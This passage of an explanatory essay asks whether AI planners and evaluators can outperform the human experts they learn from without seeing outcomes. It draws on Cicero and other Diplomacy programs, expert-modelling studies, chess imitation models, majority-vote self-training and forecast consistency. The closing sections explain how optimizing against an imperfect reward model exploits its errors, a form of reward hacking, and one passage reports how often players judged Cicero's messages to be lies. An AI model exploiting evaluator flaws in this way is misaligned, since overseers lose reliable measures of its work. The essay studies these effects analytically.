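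DORA, the program that was superhuman only in two-player Diplomacy, trained on as many game results as its computers could generate, but on no human data. In the seven-player tournament, it averaged 13% over 50 games and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who had played at least five. DNVI, a similar program that started from a human model, did only slightly better, averaging 15% in the pool of programs compared with DORA's 13%, because its training did not keep it close to human play. Diplodocus avoided this problem by penalising departures from human play throughout self-play.

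SearchBot and piKL-HedgeBot did much better than their models of people, using a fairly modest number of game results. It is not known how well they would have done without any.

### An evaluator that learns only from opinions

Diplomacy would be a good place to find out, because its games produce final scores to check against, which most fields without outcome feedback lack. Experienced players could look at positions from the middle of games and estimate each player's eventual share of the score, without seeing how the games ended. Researchers would train a value function on these estimates, keep the rules, the imitation policy and the search as they were, and enter the program in a league. They would use the final scores only to measure how well it played.

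If the program beat the people whose opinions it learned from, that would be good evidence for the hopeful argument that search can build on people's ability to recognise good positions. If it did no better, or kept choosing positions those people overrate, that would support the opposing argument.

It is hard to guess which would happen. A single opinion could be much more informative than a single result. Suppose that game scores typically differ from a position's true value by 28 points and an expert's estimates by 7. One estimate is then about as informative as 16 results, because averaging 16 results cuts their typical error to a quarter. But averaging reduces only errors that vary from one judgment to the next. If all the experts overrate Turkey's corner of the board by 5 points, the average of a million estimates will still be 5 points too high, and the planner will tend to favour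 moves that look good because of the mistake.

There is a little evidence that Diplomacy experts can recognise strong play. Three of them reviewed games from the Diplodocus tournament without knowing which program was which, and all three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest. But they were judging whole games, where they could presumably see how well each program was doing, and that is easier than judging a single position in 1904.

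Even if this experiment succeeded, it would not show that the method works for research strategy. Diplomacy experts have seen many games end, so their opinions already reflect a lot of outcome feedback. The same is true of the people who hand-wrote much of the evaluator for the chess computer Deep Blue.

A harder test would have the planner learn from people who know the rules but have only played the first few years of a game and have never learned who won. It would also remove player ratings from the imitation policy and replace the exact rules with a learned simulator that makes mistakes. If the planner still beat the people it learned from, we would have much more reason to expect that a planner for ten-year strategies could do so too.

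### Was Cicero's dialogue weaker for lack of results?

Within Cicero, the messages come closest to this experiment, because game results had little influence on how the program wrote them. Results affected the messages mainly through the planner's choice of moves to discuss and through one of the filters. Cicero never learned which ways of asking for support had helped to win games.

Adding conversation to self-play would also have risked teaching agents to communicate successfully in a language that people couldn't interpret, as happened in earlier experiments that Bakhtin and colleagues cite.

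Talking helped Cicero coordinate with people. In its league games, Cicero successfully coordinated a move with another player an average of 2.6 times per game, with one supporting the move and the other carrying it out. The average would have been 2.1 if Cicero had submitted the orders it preferred before any talk that turn. Human players averaged 3.5.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested Cicero's persuasiveness in 24 games with people. Before each round of talks, the human players entered the orders they planned to give. Software then identified the moves that players suggested to one another in their messages. It counted a suggestion as successful if the recipient had not planned the move but then made it. Suggestions to people succeeded 21.1% of the time when they came from other people and 10.9% when they came from Cicero. The software missed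 some successes and counted some false ones, so these rates are approximate, but the gap is large.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but several copies of it played in each game. They held 99 of the 168 seats, or 59%, so Cicero would have won about 14 games if every seat had been equally likely to win. Better evidence of its strength is that it finished with more supply centres, on average, than people who played the same country. The difference was large for Austria, at 7.9 centres to 1.0, and small for Italy, at 4.1 to 3.9.

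Some of the gap in persuasion may have come from distrust, since people can reject a sensible proposal because they doubt the sender. Unlike the players in the 2022 league, these players knew they were facing a program, and they became fairly good at identifying it. They marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. Yet a rough automated check found broken commitments in only 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, compared with 1.5% of people's messages to one another.

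Cicero's way of choosing suggestions may also have lowered its success rate. It tended to propose moves that the recipient seemed likely to make anyway, and a suggestion can't count as persuasion if the recipient had already planned the move.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which three copies could send messages and four could not. They compared different kinds of messages with random ones from old games. Messages about specific moves did best, adding an average of 0.2 supply centres (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

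The benefit of communication was therefore negligible. However, copies of one program probably need to talk less than people do, because they already plan in the same way. Bakhtin and colleagues found a somewhat larger effect with a version that neither sent nor used messages. It averaged 10.5% against six copies of the full program, below the 14.3% that an average player would score.

The weak dialogue has plausible explanations other than the lack of outcome feedback. For example, the message model had 2.7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. A larger model would probably contradict itself less and give better reasons for its proposals.

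The intents that guided the messages were also narrow. They could specify moves, but not whether a message should ask a question, explain a decision or reveal useful information. Bakhtin and colleagues considered richer intents but thought these would be harder to label in the human records and for the planner to choose.

The narrow intents and the lack of feedback are partly the same problem. To decide whether to reveal a secret to an ally, the planner would need to estimate how valuable the ally's trust will be later. It could learn this from the results of games that include conversations, or from a very good model of how people build and lose trust, but Cicero had neither. A larger message model could write a more convincing message and still be unable to estimate whether sending it would help, though it might have learned some of this from the much larger body of human writing it was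 trained on.

The newer language-model programs for Diplomacy don't settle the question. DipLLM, from 2025, plays only the no-press game, so it doesn't test dialogue. *Democratizing Diplomacy* has general-purpose language models play the full game, but they differ from Cicero in both how they plan and how they write. A cleaner experiment would keep Cicero's planner and replace only its message model, once with a larger model trained only to imitate people and once with a model also trained on game results. If the larger imitation model persuaded people as often as human players do, that would show that Cicero's dialogue wasn't limited by a lack of game results.

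## Can removing noise and inconsistency beat the experts being copied?

Every Diplomacy program that beat people had learned from the results of games. But some improvement is possible without any results, because experts apply their knowledge inconsistently. A clinician who reads the same patient's file twice may reach different conclusions, perhaps because she was tired the second time. A model that predicts her judgments from the file alone can't predict her tiredness, so it leaves out errors of that kind.

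### A model of the expert against the expert

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested this idea on 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, based on the patient's 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. The patients already had a clear diagnosis from a hospital or clinic, so the ratings could be checked.

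For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear model, a formula that multiplies each of the 11 scores by a weight and adds up the results. He chose the weights to predict that psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses. Psychologists call this method *judgmental bootstrapping*. He then compared each formula with the psychologist it modeled.

| Source of the judgment | Correlation with the diagnosis |
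|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Typical model of a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Most accurate model of a psychologist | 0.43 |
| Linear formula fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |

A correlation of 0 means the judgments are useless as a guide to the diagnosis, and 1 means they match it perfectly. The typical gain was small, but 86% of the models beat the psychologist they were fitted to. When Goldberg fitted the models to only a tenth of the profiles and compared them with the psychologists on the rest, the models still did better 72% of the time.

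The gain was small because the formula loses something too. An equation from the 1960s splits a judge's accuracy into two parts:

$$r_{\text{judge}} = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}, \qquad r_{\text{model}} = G\,R_e.$$

$R_e$ is the accuracy of the best possible linear formula, here 0.46. $G$ is the correlation between that formula's predictions and those of the judge's own formula, and it averaged 0.68. $R_s$ measures how consistently the judge follows her own formula, and it averaged 0.77. $C$, which averaged only 0.08, is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained, so it captures any insight of hers that a weighted sum misses.

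Replacing the psychologist with her model amounts to setting $R_s$ to 1 and dropping the term with $C$. Perfect consistency raises the linear term from about 0.24 to 0.31, and dropping the other term subtracts about 0.05. The model is slightly more accurate because these psychologists lost more accuracy through inconsistency than they gained from insight the model doesn't capture.

Averaging the judgments of all 29 psychologists worked better than modelling a typical one. A model of the average scored 0.33, slightly worse than the average itself, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. Judgmental bootstrapping therefore beat the typical expert but not the panel. It takes much less expert time than a panel, though, because the experts need to judge only enough cases to fit the formula.

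The formula fitted to the diagnoses did even better. The best model of a psychologist came close to it, but without the diagnoses nobody could have known which model to choose. Goldberg found that the more consistent psychologists were no more accurate than the others, which is possible because a psychologist can apply a bad rule consistently. Closeness to the group's average was not a reliable guide to accuracy either.

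Goldberg also quotes a 1965 warning by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if the judges share a misconception about how much some piece of information matters, a model of them will also give it the wrong weight.

### How far the result extends

The finding has held up well. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined studies of 259 judgment tasks, with almost 320,000 judgments. The version published in 2008 counts 249 tasks. People's judgments had an average correlation of 0.55 with the right answers, compared with 0.64 for linear models of the same people. The models' figure is somewhat inflated because it comes from the cases used to fit them. But *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* argues that analyses like this one understate the models' advantage because they do not correct for methodological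 artifacts.

Models had the largest advantage where the task was predictable and the judge inconsistent, as the economist Colin Camerer had also found in 1981. The advantage shrank when judges had more expertise, and when they had to find or infer the relevant facts instead of receiving them as a list. Research strategy is a task that favours models less. Much of a director's skill may lie in noticing that a proposal depends on a material nobody can make yet, and a formula cannot take that into account unless it is among its inputs.

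Most of these tasks were also laboratory exercises with only two or three pieces of information. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, found that models had a larger advantage when the criterion for the right answer was objective than when it was subjective, as it usually is for research quality.

In the same studies, Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that telling people the right answer after each judgment (outcome feedback) improved their performance. Telling them how the cues related to the answer did help, but someone must already know those relationships. If people learn so little from the outcomes they see, their records may contain lessons they have missed.

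It is less clear that the model's success comes from the expert's own way of weighing the facts. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes graduate admissions at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with how the faculty later rated the students. A formula using test scores, grades and the selectivity of each student's college was fitted to the later ratings and reached 0.38 on students it had not been fitted to. Giving the three measures equal weight reached 0.48. The committee's figure is based on only 23 students, so the exact size of the gap is unreliable, but setting equal weights required neither outcomes nor the committee's opinion of how much each measure mattered.

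Dawes concludes that experts know what to look for but are bad at combining what they find. In one of his examples, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each biopsy and then rated overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but the features did when a researcher combined them in a formula fitted to survival times.

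The main published exception that Dawes knew of involved 43 bank loan officers who predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly on average, while models of their judgments classified 72% correctly. But some of the financial ratios had very lopsided distributions. After Goldberg rescaled them, 72% of the models beat the officers they copied.

A modern imitation policy can read the whole proposal instead of a few scores, and it is not limited to weighted sums. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* reanalysed the clinicians' ratings that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected, which Goldberg also drew on, and found that some nonlinear models fitted them better than the linear one. A richer model should lose less of the expert's insight, but it can also copy more of her mistakes, because a good model can learn to predict any mistake she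 makes regularly.

### What averaging and voting can remove

A model trained on many people can also cancel errors that differ between them. How much it cancels depends on how similar the errors are. Suppose that each of $N$ experts estimates the same quantity, that each expert's error has a standard deviation of $s$, and that the errors of any two experts have a correlation of $r$. The variance of the average is

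$$\frac{1}{N^2}\Big(N s^2 + N(N-1)\,r s^2\Big) = s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{N}\right).$$

As $N$ grows, the second part shrinks towards zero but the first stays at $s^2 r$. If the experts also share a bias $b$, an error of the same size in every case, the typical (root-mean-square) error is the square root of the sum of $b^2$ and this variance. For $s = 10$ and $b = 4$, this error falls as follows.

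| Number of experts | Typical error if r = 0.3 | Typical error if r = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| 5 | 7.7 | 6.0 |
| 20 | 7.0 | 4.6 |
| Unlimited | 6.8 | 4.0 |

The correlated errors might come from a misleading report that all the experts read before judging one case. The bias might come from a belief they bring to every case, such as that large institutes do better science. Averaging their judgments removes neither. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging five experts already gives most of the possible improvement, so adding a few who had read different things would help more than adding a thousand who had read the same report.

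Voting on a single answer has the same limit, and it can also be less accurate than a single voter. If 15 people answer independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 79% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, and everyone who is wrong gives the same wrong answer, the majority is right about 21% of the time.

Most sets of questions contain some of each kind. Suppose that people are right 70% of the time on four fifths of the questions, but only 20% of the time on the remaining fifth, where most of them share a misconception. A vote of 15 people raises overall accuracy from 60% to 76%, but lowers accuracy on the questions with the misconception from 20% to less than 1%. If nobody can check the answers, nobody can tell the two kinds of question apart, because the vote produces a clear majority on both.

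### Imitators that outplay the people they copy

A model trained to predict what people do can produce the result of such a vote without anyone organising one. Suppose that in some chess position 40% of players find the best move, and 15% make each of four different mistakes. A model that has learned these probabilities will make a mistake 60% of the time if it draws its moves in the same proportions, but it will find the best move every time if it always picks the most likely one. A setting called *temperature* controls this. At a temperature of 1 the model draws from its predictions unchanged, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely option.

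Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Transcendence* with models trained on games from the chess site Lichess. Three models learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The models predicted the text of a game record, without search or a picture of the board. The records included the result, but in the example Zhang and colleagues give, it comes after the moves, so the model could not use it to decide which side's moves to imitate.

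At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. Under the usual rating formulas, a player rated 450 points above an opponent scores more than 90% against them, so the model trained on players up to 1000 was far stronger than anyone it had copied. The model trained on players up to 1500 also played at around 1500, so it did not exceed the best players it had copied.

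Zhang and colleagues prove that, at a temperature of 1, a model like this cannot beat its best expert in an idealised case where every expert is equally likely to have supplied each example. The model's results are then the average of the experts' results, which cannot be higher than the best expert's. At low temperatures, the model beats the best expert exactly when always making the most common choice would. This can happen when the model copies a single expert who knows the right answer but sometimes picks at random, or several experts who are each right about different things and guess at random about everything else.

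In the chess games, lowering the temperature raised the model's chance of winning by an average of about 2 percentage points per position, as estimated by the chess program Stockfish. The gain came mostly from large improvements in a few positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably and then blunder at a critical moment, each in their own way.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 does not play like a 2000 who makes random mistakes. In common positions, the moves of players rated up to 1500 also varied less than those of the weaker groups. It makes sense that better players would have less noise to remove, though three groups of players are little evidence for a general rule.

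The Maia chess models show a similar pattern. According to Jacob and colleagues, the weakest ones appear to beat the players they imitate when run at a low temperature, because individual mistakes average out. But as the players being imitated get stronger, the models improve much less than the players do. The strongest model falls short of the people it copies except in very fast games, where people have little time to calculate and rely on intuition. In Go, models trained only to imitate top players' games have not got past the middle ranks of expert play on the servers where they compete.

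Imitation probably falls short here because it misses the planning behind strong players' moves. A model of the best research directors could have the same problem if it learned only from their decisions. It might do better if it also learned from their memos and arguments, as long as these record how they actually decided.

A model can also leave out more than random mistakes. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when people know different things. They built a network of facts about fictional people and places, created simulated experts who were right about some facts and wrong about others, and trained a small language model on the experts' writing.

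When the experts made independent mistakes, voting was enough to beat them. With 100 experts who each had 20% of the facts right, the model got more than 80% right at a temperature of 0. The experts' wrong answers were scattered across many possibilities, so the right answer was usually the most common even though most experts had missed it.

But non-experts often share the same misconceptions about a subject, as Abreu and colleagues point out. A model can then succeed only if experts write more about the subject than non-experts do. In their simulations, the model could learn most of the facts even when each expert knew only a small part of them, as long as experts wrote mainly about what they knew. This condition holds reasonably well for cryptography or international law. It is much less certain for questions about the future of a research field, where the people with the best judgment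 are hard to identify and the most confident may write the most.

A model can also combine facts that no single expert has put together. A chemist may know that a new battery needs a cheap membrane, and a manufacturer may know that such membranes will soon be cheap. Abreu and colleagues tested this ability with questions that needed two facts from different experts. They argue that a model can answer such questions if it learns the facts as reusable pieces instead of memorising whole answers. For a director choosing a strategy, this is probably the most valuable of these abilities because it can produce an option that no adviser would have proposed, though it still relies on each fact being true.

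Zhang and colleagues caution that removing noise is no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not have devised.

### Training on agreement

At a low temperature, a model gives its most common answer each time. Engineers can also make this behavior permanent through training, without supplying the right answers. The model answers a question many times, and the training rewards every answer that matches the most common one.

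*CPMöbius* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this method in mathematics. One language model, the coach, invented problems, and another, the player, answered each one several times. To exclude problems that were too easy or too hard, the system kept only those on which between 20% and 80% of the player's answers matched the most common one. For one player with 7 billion parameters, accuracy rose by an average of 4.9 percentage points across several mathematics tests.

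The method still used some outcome feedback, although Li and colleagues call it data-free. They rewarded the coach partly for the player's improvement on a fixed set of test problems, and measuring that improvement requires an answer key. The player had no access to the key, but the key influenced which problems it practised on.

Mathematics also suits this method unusually well. Wrong calculations mostly lead to different answers, while correct ones all lead to the same answer, so agreement is good evidence of correctness. But on questions of strategy, people often agree because they have all heard the same conventional view, and a model trained on their writing will have learned that view too.

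Training then makes the problem worse. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. With 15 attempts, the wrong answer wins the vote about 79% of the time and earns the reward. Training makes that answer more common, so it wins more often in the next round. The model ends up giving the wrong answer almost every time, although it began by giving the right one 40% of the time. A model could also earn a perfect reward for agreement by giving the same answer to every question.

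Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, make the same objection to rewards that come entirely from a model's own outputs. They note that an earlier method, Evol-RL, included a reward for novelty to counter "cognitive collapse" under majority voting. Li and colleagues also list collapse and repetitive behaviour among the failures of label-free training.

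Gorbett and Shirazi propose using a different model as the judge. An answer gets a higher reward when this second model assigns a higher probability to its sequence of words. Because the judge is not the model that wrote the answers, it can correct mistakes that the first model makes every time. The method doesn't need a vote, so it also works for essays and advice, where no two answers are identical.

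They trained small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, mostly using a somewhat larger model as the judge. Two leading AI systems then compared answers from before and after training, and the trained models won between 52.5% and 71.4% of the comparisons. In a separate test with one of the small models, an untrained judge with random weights still produced a win rate of 55.8%, compared with 70% for the best judges, so part of the gain did not depend on the quality of the judge.

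This is good evidence that a weak model can learn from a stronger one without labels, but the experiment did not test whether the student could outperform its teacher. Gorbett and Shirazi acknowledge that the reward measures how unsurprising an answer is, not whether it is correct, so an unusually good strategy would probably score badly.

### Forecasts that have to add up

Contradictions between answers to different questions always reveal a mistake, even before the outcome is known. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance that a new method will work and a 60% chance that it won't, at least one of the figures is wrong. Agreement between separate answers to the same question is less reliable evidence, because the answers can agree and still be wrong.

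A correction can even be certain to improve the forecasts. The Brier score measures a forecast's error as the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The two forecasts above add up to 1.1, so the smallest correction to make them add up to 1 takes 0.05 from each, leaving 0.45 and 0.55.

| | Error of 0.50 and 0.60 | Error of 0.45 and 0.55 |
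|---|---|---|
| The method works | 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.610 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 |
| The method fails | 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.410 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 |

The total error falls by 0.005 either way, for a geometric reason. The two forecasts form a point, (0.5, 0.6), on a graph with the probability of success on one axis and the probability of failure on the other. The possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts, those that add up to 1, lie on the straight line between them. The total error is the squared distance from the forecast to the outcome that occurs. The shortest path from (0.5, 0.6) to the line meets it at a right angle, so by Pythagoras' theorem, moving to the line reduces the squared distance to each outcome by the square of the distance moved, which is 0.05² + 0.05², or 0.005.

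The same argument works for larger sets of questions, where the coherent forecasts fill a solid shape whose corners are the possible outcomes. Moving a forecast from outside this shape to the nearest point inside brings it closer to every corner. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved this for squared error, and Joel Predd and colleagues extended it in 2009 to a wide class of scoring rules.

The guaranteed gain is only as large as the contradiction, about 1% of the total error in this example. If a forecaster gave a 90% chance to both success and failure, the correction would cut the total error from 0.82 to 0.50, but a director would learn nothing from the resulting two forecasts of 50%. A forecaster whose probabilities already add up to 100% gains nothing, even if she is badly wrong.

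The guarantee also covers only the total error. If the method works, the forecast of its success has become slightly worse, falling from 0.50 to 0.45, while the forecast of failure has improved by more. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) uses this as an argument against simple corrections. In its example, a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. This is impossible, because anyone who wins by 5% has also won by 1%. The smallest correction makes both figures 45%. If the true chances were 40% and 30%, the correction reduces the combined error, but it gives anyone who needed only the first figure a worse forecast, because that figure was already correct.

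Yuan and colleagues wanted to use the reasoning behind each forecast to decide which forecast to change. They began with a forecaster that combined the language model GPT-5.1 with a news search, and gave it 1,587 questions about future events. For each question, another model wrote related ones, such as questions about the opposite event or a higher threshold. A smaller language model then read each group of forecasts and the reasons for them, and produced new probabilities. Yuan and colleagues had trained this smaller model on earlier questions with known outcomes, rewarding it for accuracy, consistency and staying close to the original forecasts.

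They measured the change in the Brier score on the original questions only, so the theorem did not guarantee an improvement. They also tried simpler methods and versions of their own method with parts removed.

| Method | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Smallest correction that makes the forecasts consistent | −2.8% |
| GPT-5.1 revises the forecasts after reading the group and its reasoning | −5.8% |
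| Average of ten separate forecasts of each question | −6.6% |
| Smaller model trained on outcomes | −9.3% |
| The same, without the reward for consistency | −9.7% |
| The same, with ten forecasts of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% |
| The same, without the reasoning | −2.7% |

The trained model made the forecasts far more consistent, cutting most kinds of contradiction by 80% to 90%, but that does not seem to be why they became more accurate. The model did about as well without the reward for consistency, or when it saw no related questions. It lost most of its advantage when it could not read the reasoning, which suggests that judging which forecast rests on better evidence is more useful than detecting that two forecasts conflict.

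When Yuan and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to make the forecasts consistent without showing it the reasoning behind them, the revised forecasts satisfied every constraint but scored 4% worse. Making the smallest correction that satisfied the constraints would not have worsened the score, but GPT-5.1 produced its own new probabilities, one of infinitely many consistent sets.

Averaging ten forecasts achieved about two thirds of the trained model's improvement without using any outcomes. It also removed many contradictions, since some of them were only noise. The remaining third of the improvement may not be real, because the difference in accuracy between averaging and the trained model was small enough to be chance. The difference between the trained model and GPT-5.1 reading the reasoning was also small enough to be chance.

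A research director could ask today for ten separate forecasts of whether each programme will succeed, and average them. She could also check that her estimate for success by 2032 isn't higher than the one for 2036. Training a model as Yuan and colleagues did would be harder, because they had about a year of resolved questions to train on, and almost none of her ten-year questions will have resolved.

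## What does search gain when its scores are only estimates?

Averaging several forecasts makes an estimate less noisy. A planner instead uses estimates to compare many options and pick the one with the highest score. An option can score highest because it is good or because the evaluator overrates it, and the value of search depends on which happens more often.

### One wrong score

In the three-move example, people chose the common move 60% of the time, the less common move 30% and the rare move 10%. The evaluator correctly valued these moves at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 of the final score. Now suppose the rare move is worth only 0.05, perhaps because it invites a counterattack that the evaluator misses and most players have learned to fear. The evaluator still values it at 0.4, so the planner makes the same choices as before.

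| Policy | Probability of the rare move | Average value by the evaluator's scores | True average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.125 |
| λ = 1 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.125 |
| λ = 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| λ = 0.01 | almost 1 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

At a λ of 0.01, the planner's estimate more than doubles while the true value falls by more than half. A λ of 1 does almost no harm because it keeps the planner close to human play, but for the same reason it would have gained almost nothing from an accurate score.

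Choosing λ is in effect a bet on the evaluator. Moving from imitation to a λ of 0.01 gains 0.24 if the rare move is worth 0.4 and loses 0.075 if it is worth 0.05, so it helps on average if the chance that the move is worth 0.4 is above about 24%. But a planner that took this uncertainty into account could do better than either policy. If that chance is 30%, for example, the rare move is worth 0.155 on average, less than the 0.2 from the less common move.

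Cicero chose its own orders with a λ of 0.003, so its preference for humanlike moves would hardly have protected it from an error of this size. Its shortlist of 35 actions excluded only moves that people hardly ever make. The main protection was self-play, in which an overrated move would have kept getting bad results until its estimate came down, but a research director's evaluator gets no such correction.

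### Choosing the best of many candidates

The simplest form of search, *best-of-N*, draws N candidates from the imitation policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose a model of research directors proposes strategies whose quality follows a normal distribution, and the evaluator's score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show how much of a high score to believe. If quality has a standard deviation of $\sigma_X$ and the noise $\sigma_Z$, and both average zero, the expected quality of a candidate with score $s$ is

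$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid s] = s \cdot \frac{\sigma_X^2}{\sigma_X^2 + \sigma_Z^2}.$$

The highest of N scores averages $m_N\sqrt{\sigma_X^2+\sigma_Z^2}$, where $m_N$ is the average highest value in N draws from a standard normal distribution. Multiplying the two gives the average gain from choosing the top candidate over choosing one at random:

$$\text{gain} = m_N\,\sigma_X \cdot \frac{\sigma_X}{\sqrt{\sigma_X^2+\sigma_Z^2}}.$$

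The fraction is the correlation between score and quality. It is 1 for a perfect evaluator, 0.71 if the noise equals the spread in quality, and 0.32 if the noise is three times as large. The table gives the gain in standard deviations of quality.

| Candidates | Perfect evaluator | Noise equal to the spread in quality | Noise three times the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 0.56 |
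| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.03 |

With the noisiest of these evaluators, a planner needs 1,000 candidates to gain as much as it would from four with a perfect evaluator. Even so, a gain of 0.56 is worth having, because a strategy of that quality beats about 71% of the imitation policy's proposals. A strategy with a gain of 1.25 beats about 89%.

A better evaluator usually helps more than extra candidates. If the noise is three times the spread in quality and differs from one judgment to the next, averaging nine judgments of each candidate cuts the noise to the size of the spread. The gain from 16 candidates then rises from 0.56 to 1.25, which is more than the gain from 1,000 candidates judged once each. In Goldberg's study, the typical psychologist's ratings correlated with the diagnosis at 0.28. An evaluator whose scores correlated that well with quality would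 gain about 0.5 from 16 candidates.

In this model, more search never hurts. An evaluator with no access to outcomes can still help a planner perform well above the people it copies, as long as the evaluator's errors are unrelated to quality and very large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution.

### The optimizer's curse

The winning candidate still tends to be lower in quality than its score. When the noise equals the spread in quality, the highest-scoring of 16 candidates has an average score of 2.50 and an average quality of 1.25, so half of the apparent gain is error. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse. It occurs even when the individual estimates are unbiased, because picking the highest one favours those that happen to be too high.

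In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, which the forum page *Optimizer's curse* quotes, three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so a person who picks it can expect to be disappointed by 0.85. The expected disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, though the original paper made it shrink too fast because of a simulation mistake, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. If the true values are one standard deviation of error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 (the original paper had 0.22), and the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time. If they are three standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment is 0.07 and the highest estimate belongs to the best option 98% of the time.

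If all the estimates are equally reliable, the curse does not change which option to choose. It can still lead a director to abandon a working programme for a new one whose estimated advantage is mostly error. When some estimates are less reliable than others, the option with the highest estimate may also be the wrong one to choose.

Smith and Winkler propose moving each estimate towards the typical value for options of that kind, and moving less reliable estimates further. Suppose programmes are typically worth 5, with a standard deviation of 2. A familiar programme has an estimate of 7 with a typical error of 1, and a novel one has an estimate of 8 with a typical error of 4. The director should believe 80% of the familiar programme's estimated advantage over 5, because 2²/(2² + 1²) is 0.8, and 20% of the novel one's, because 2²/(2² + 4²) is 0.2. The corrected values are 6.6 and 5.6, so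 the familiar programme is the better choice.

She could find some of these numbers without seeing any outcomes by having the same proposals scored several times. The variation between scores of one proposal shows how noisy the evaluator is, and the remaining variation between proposals seems to show how much they differ in quality. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, notes that Smith and Winkler used a hierarchical Bayesian analysis. Such an analysis can estimate the typical spread from a whole set of options. But if every judge overrates ambitious programmes, the repeated scores will share that bias, and the method will treat it as a real difference in quality.

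### Errors that search seeks out

Shared bias is harmless if it raises every strategy's score by the same amount, say 5 points, because the ranking stays the same. Bias that favours one kind of strategy does more damage. If judges overrate confident proposals, and confidence is unrelated to quality, the bias acts like noise that averaging their scores can't remove.

Search does worse if the overrated feature tends to accompany low quality, as it might when plans sound confident because they ignore obstacles. Suppose the bias has three times the standard deviation of quality and a correlation of −0.5 with it. The correlation between score and quality is then −0.19. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 candidates instead of a random one lowers quality by a third of a standard deviation on average, and a larger search lowers it more.

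Rare but enormous errors can be just as harmful. Statisticians call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. For example, an evaluator might score 99% of strategies perfectly but give the other 1%, which are of average quality, a higher score than anything else. With 16 candidates, the chance that at least one is misjudged is 15%, and the average gain is 1.50, slightly below the perfect evaluator's 1.77. With 100 candidates, the chance rises to 63% and the gain falls to 0.92. With 1,000, the planner almost always picks a misjudged strategy and gains almost nothing. If the misjudged strategies are instead two standard deviations below average, searching 100 candidates is already worse than choosing at random.

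This evaluator would be right 99 times out of 100 in an ordinary test. A director who tried it on a few dozen past proposals might see no mistakes and then use it to search through thousands.

Gao and colleagues measured this kind of failure in language models. They studied reward models, which learn from comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Because human comparisons are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, used these to select answers, and then scored the selected answers with the gold model.

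As selection became stronger, the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-N, they found that it followed

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log N - \tfrac{N-1}{N}}.$$

Here $R$ is the gain in the gold score, and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far selection has moved from the original policy. $\alpha$ sets the initial gain, and $\beta$ sets how fast it deteriorates. The gain peaks when $d$ is $\alpha/(2\beta)$ and disappears when $d$ is twice that. If the peak came at 16 candidates, the gain would be gone at about 4,200. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000.

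They point out that normally distributed noise cannot explain the fall, because it only makes the gain smaller. They think the main cause is that selection favours answers unlike those in the training comparisons. A reward model might learn that longer answers are better, which is true for ordinary answers but not for very long ones. An evaluator of research strategies could make the same kind of error if search produced plans much more ambitious than any in the evaluator's records.

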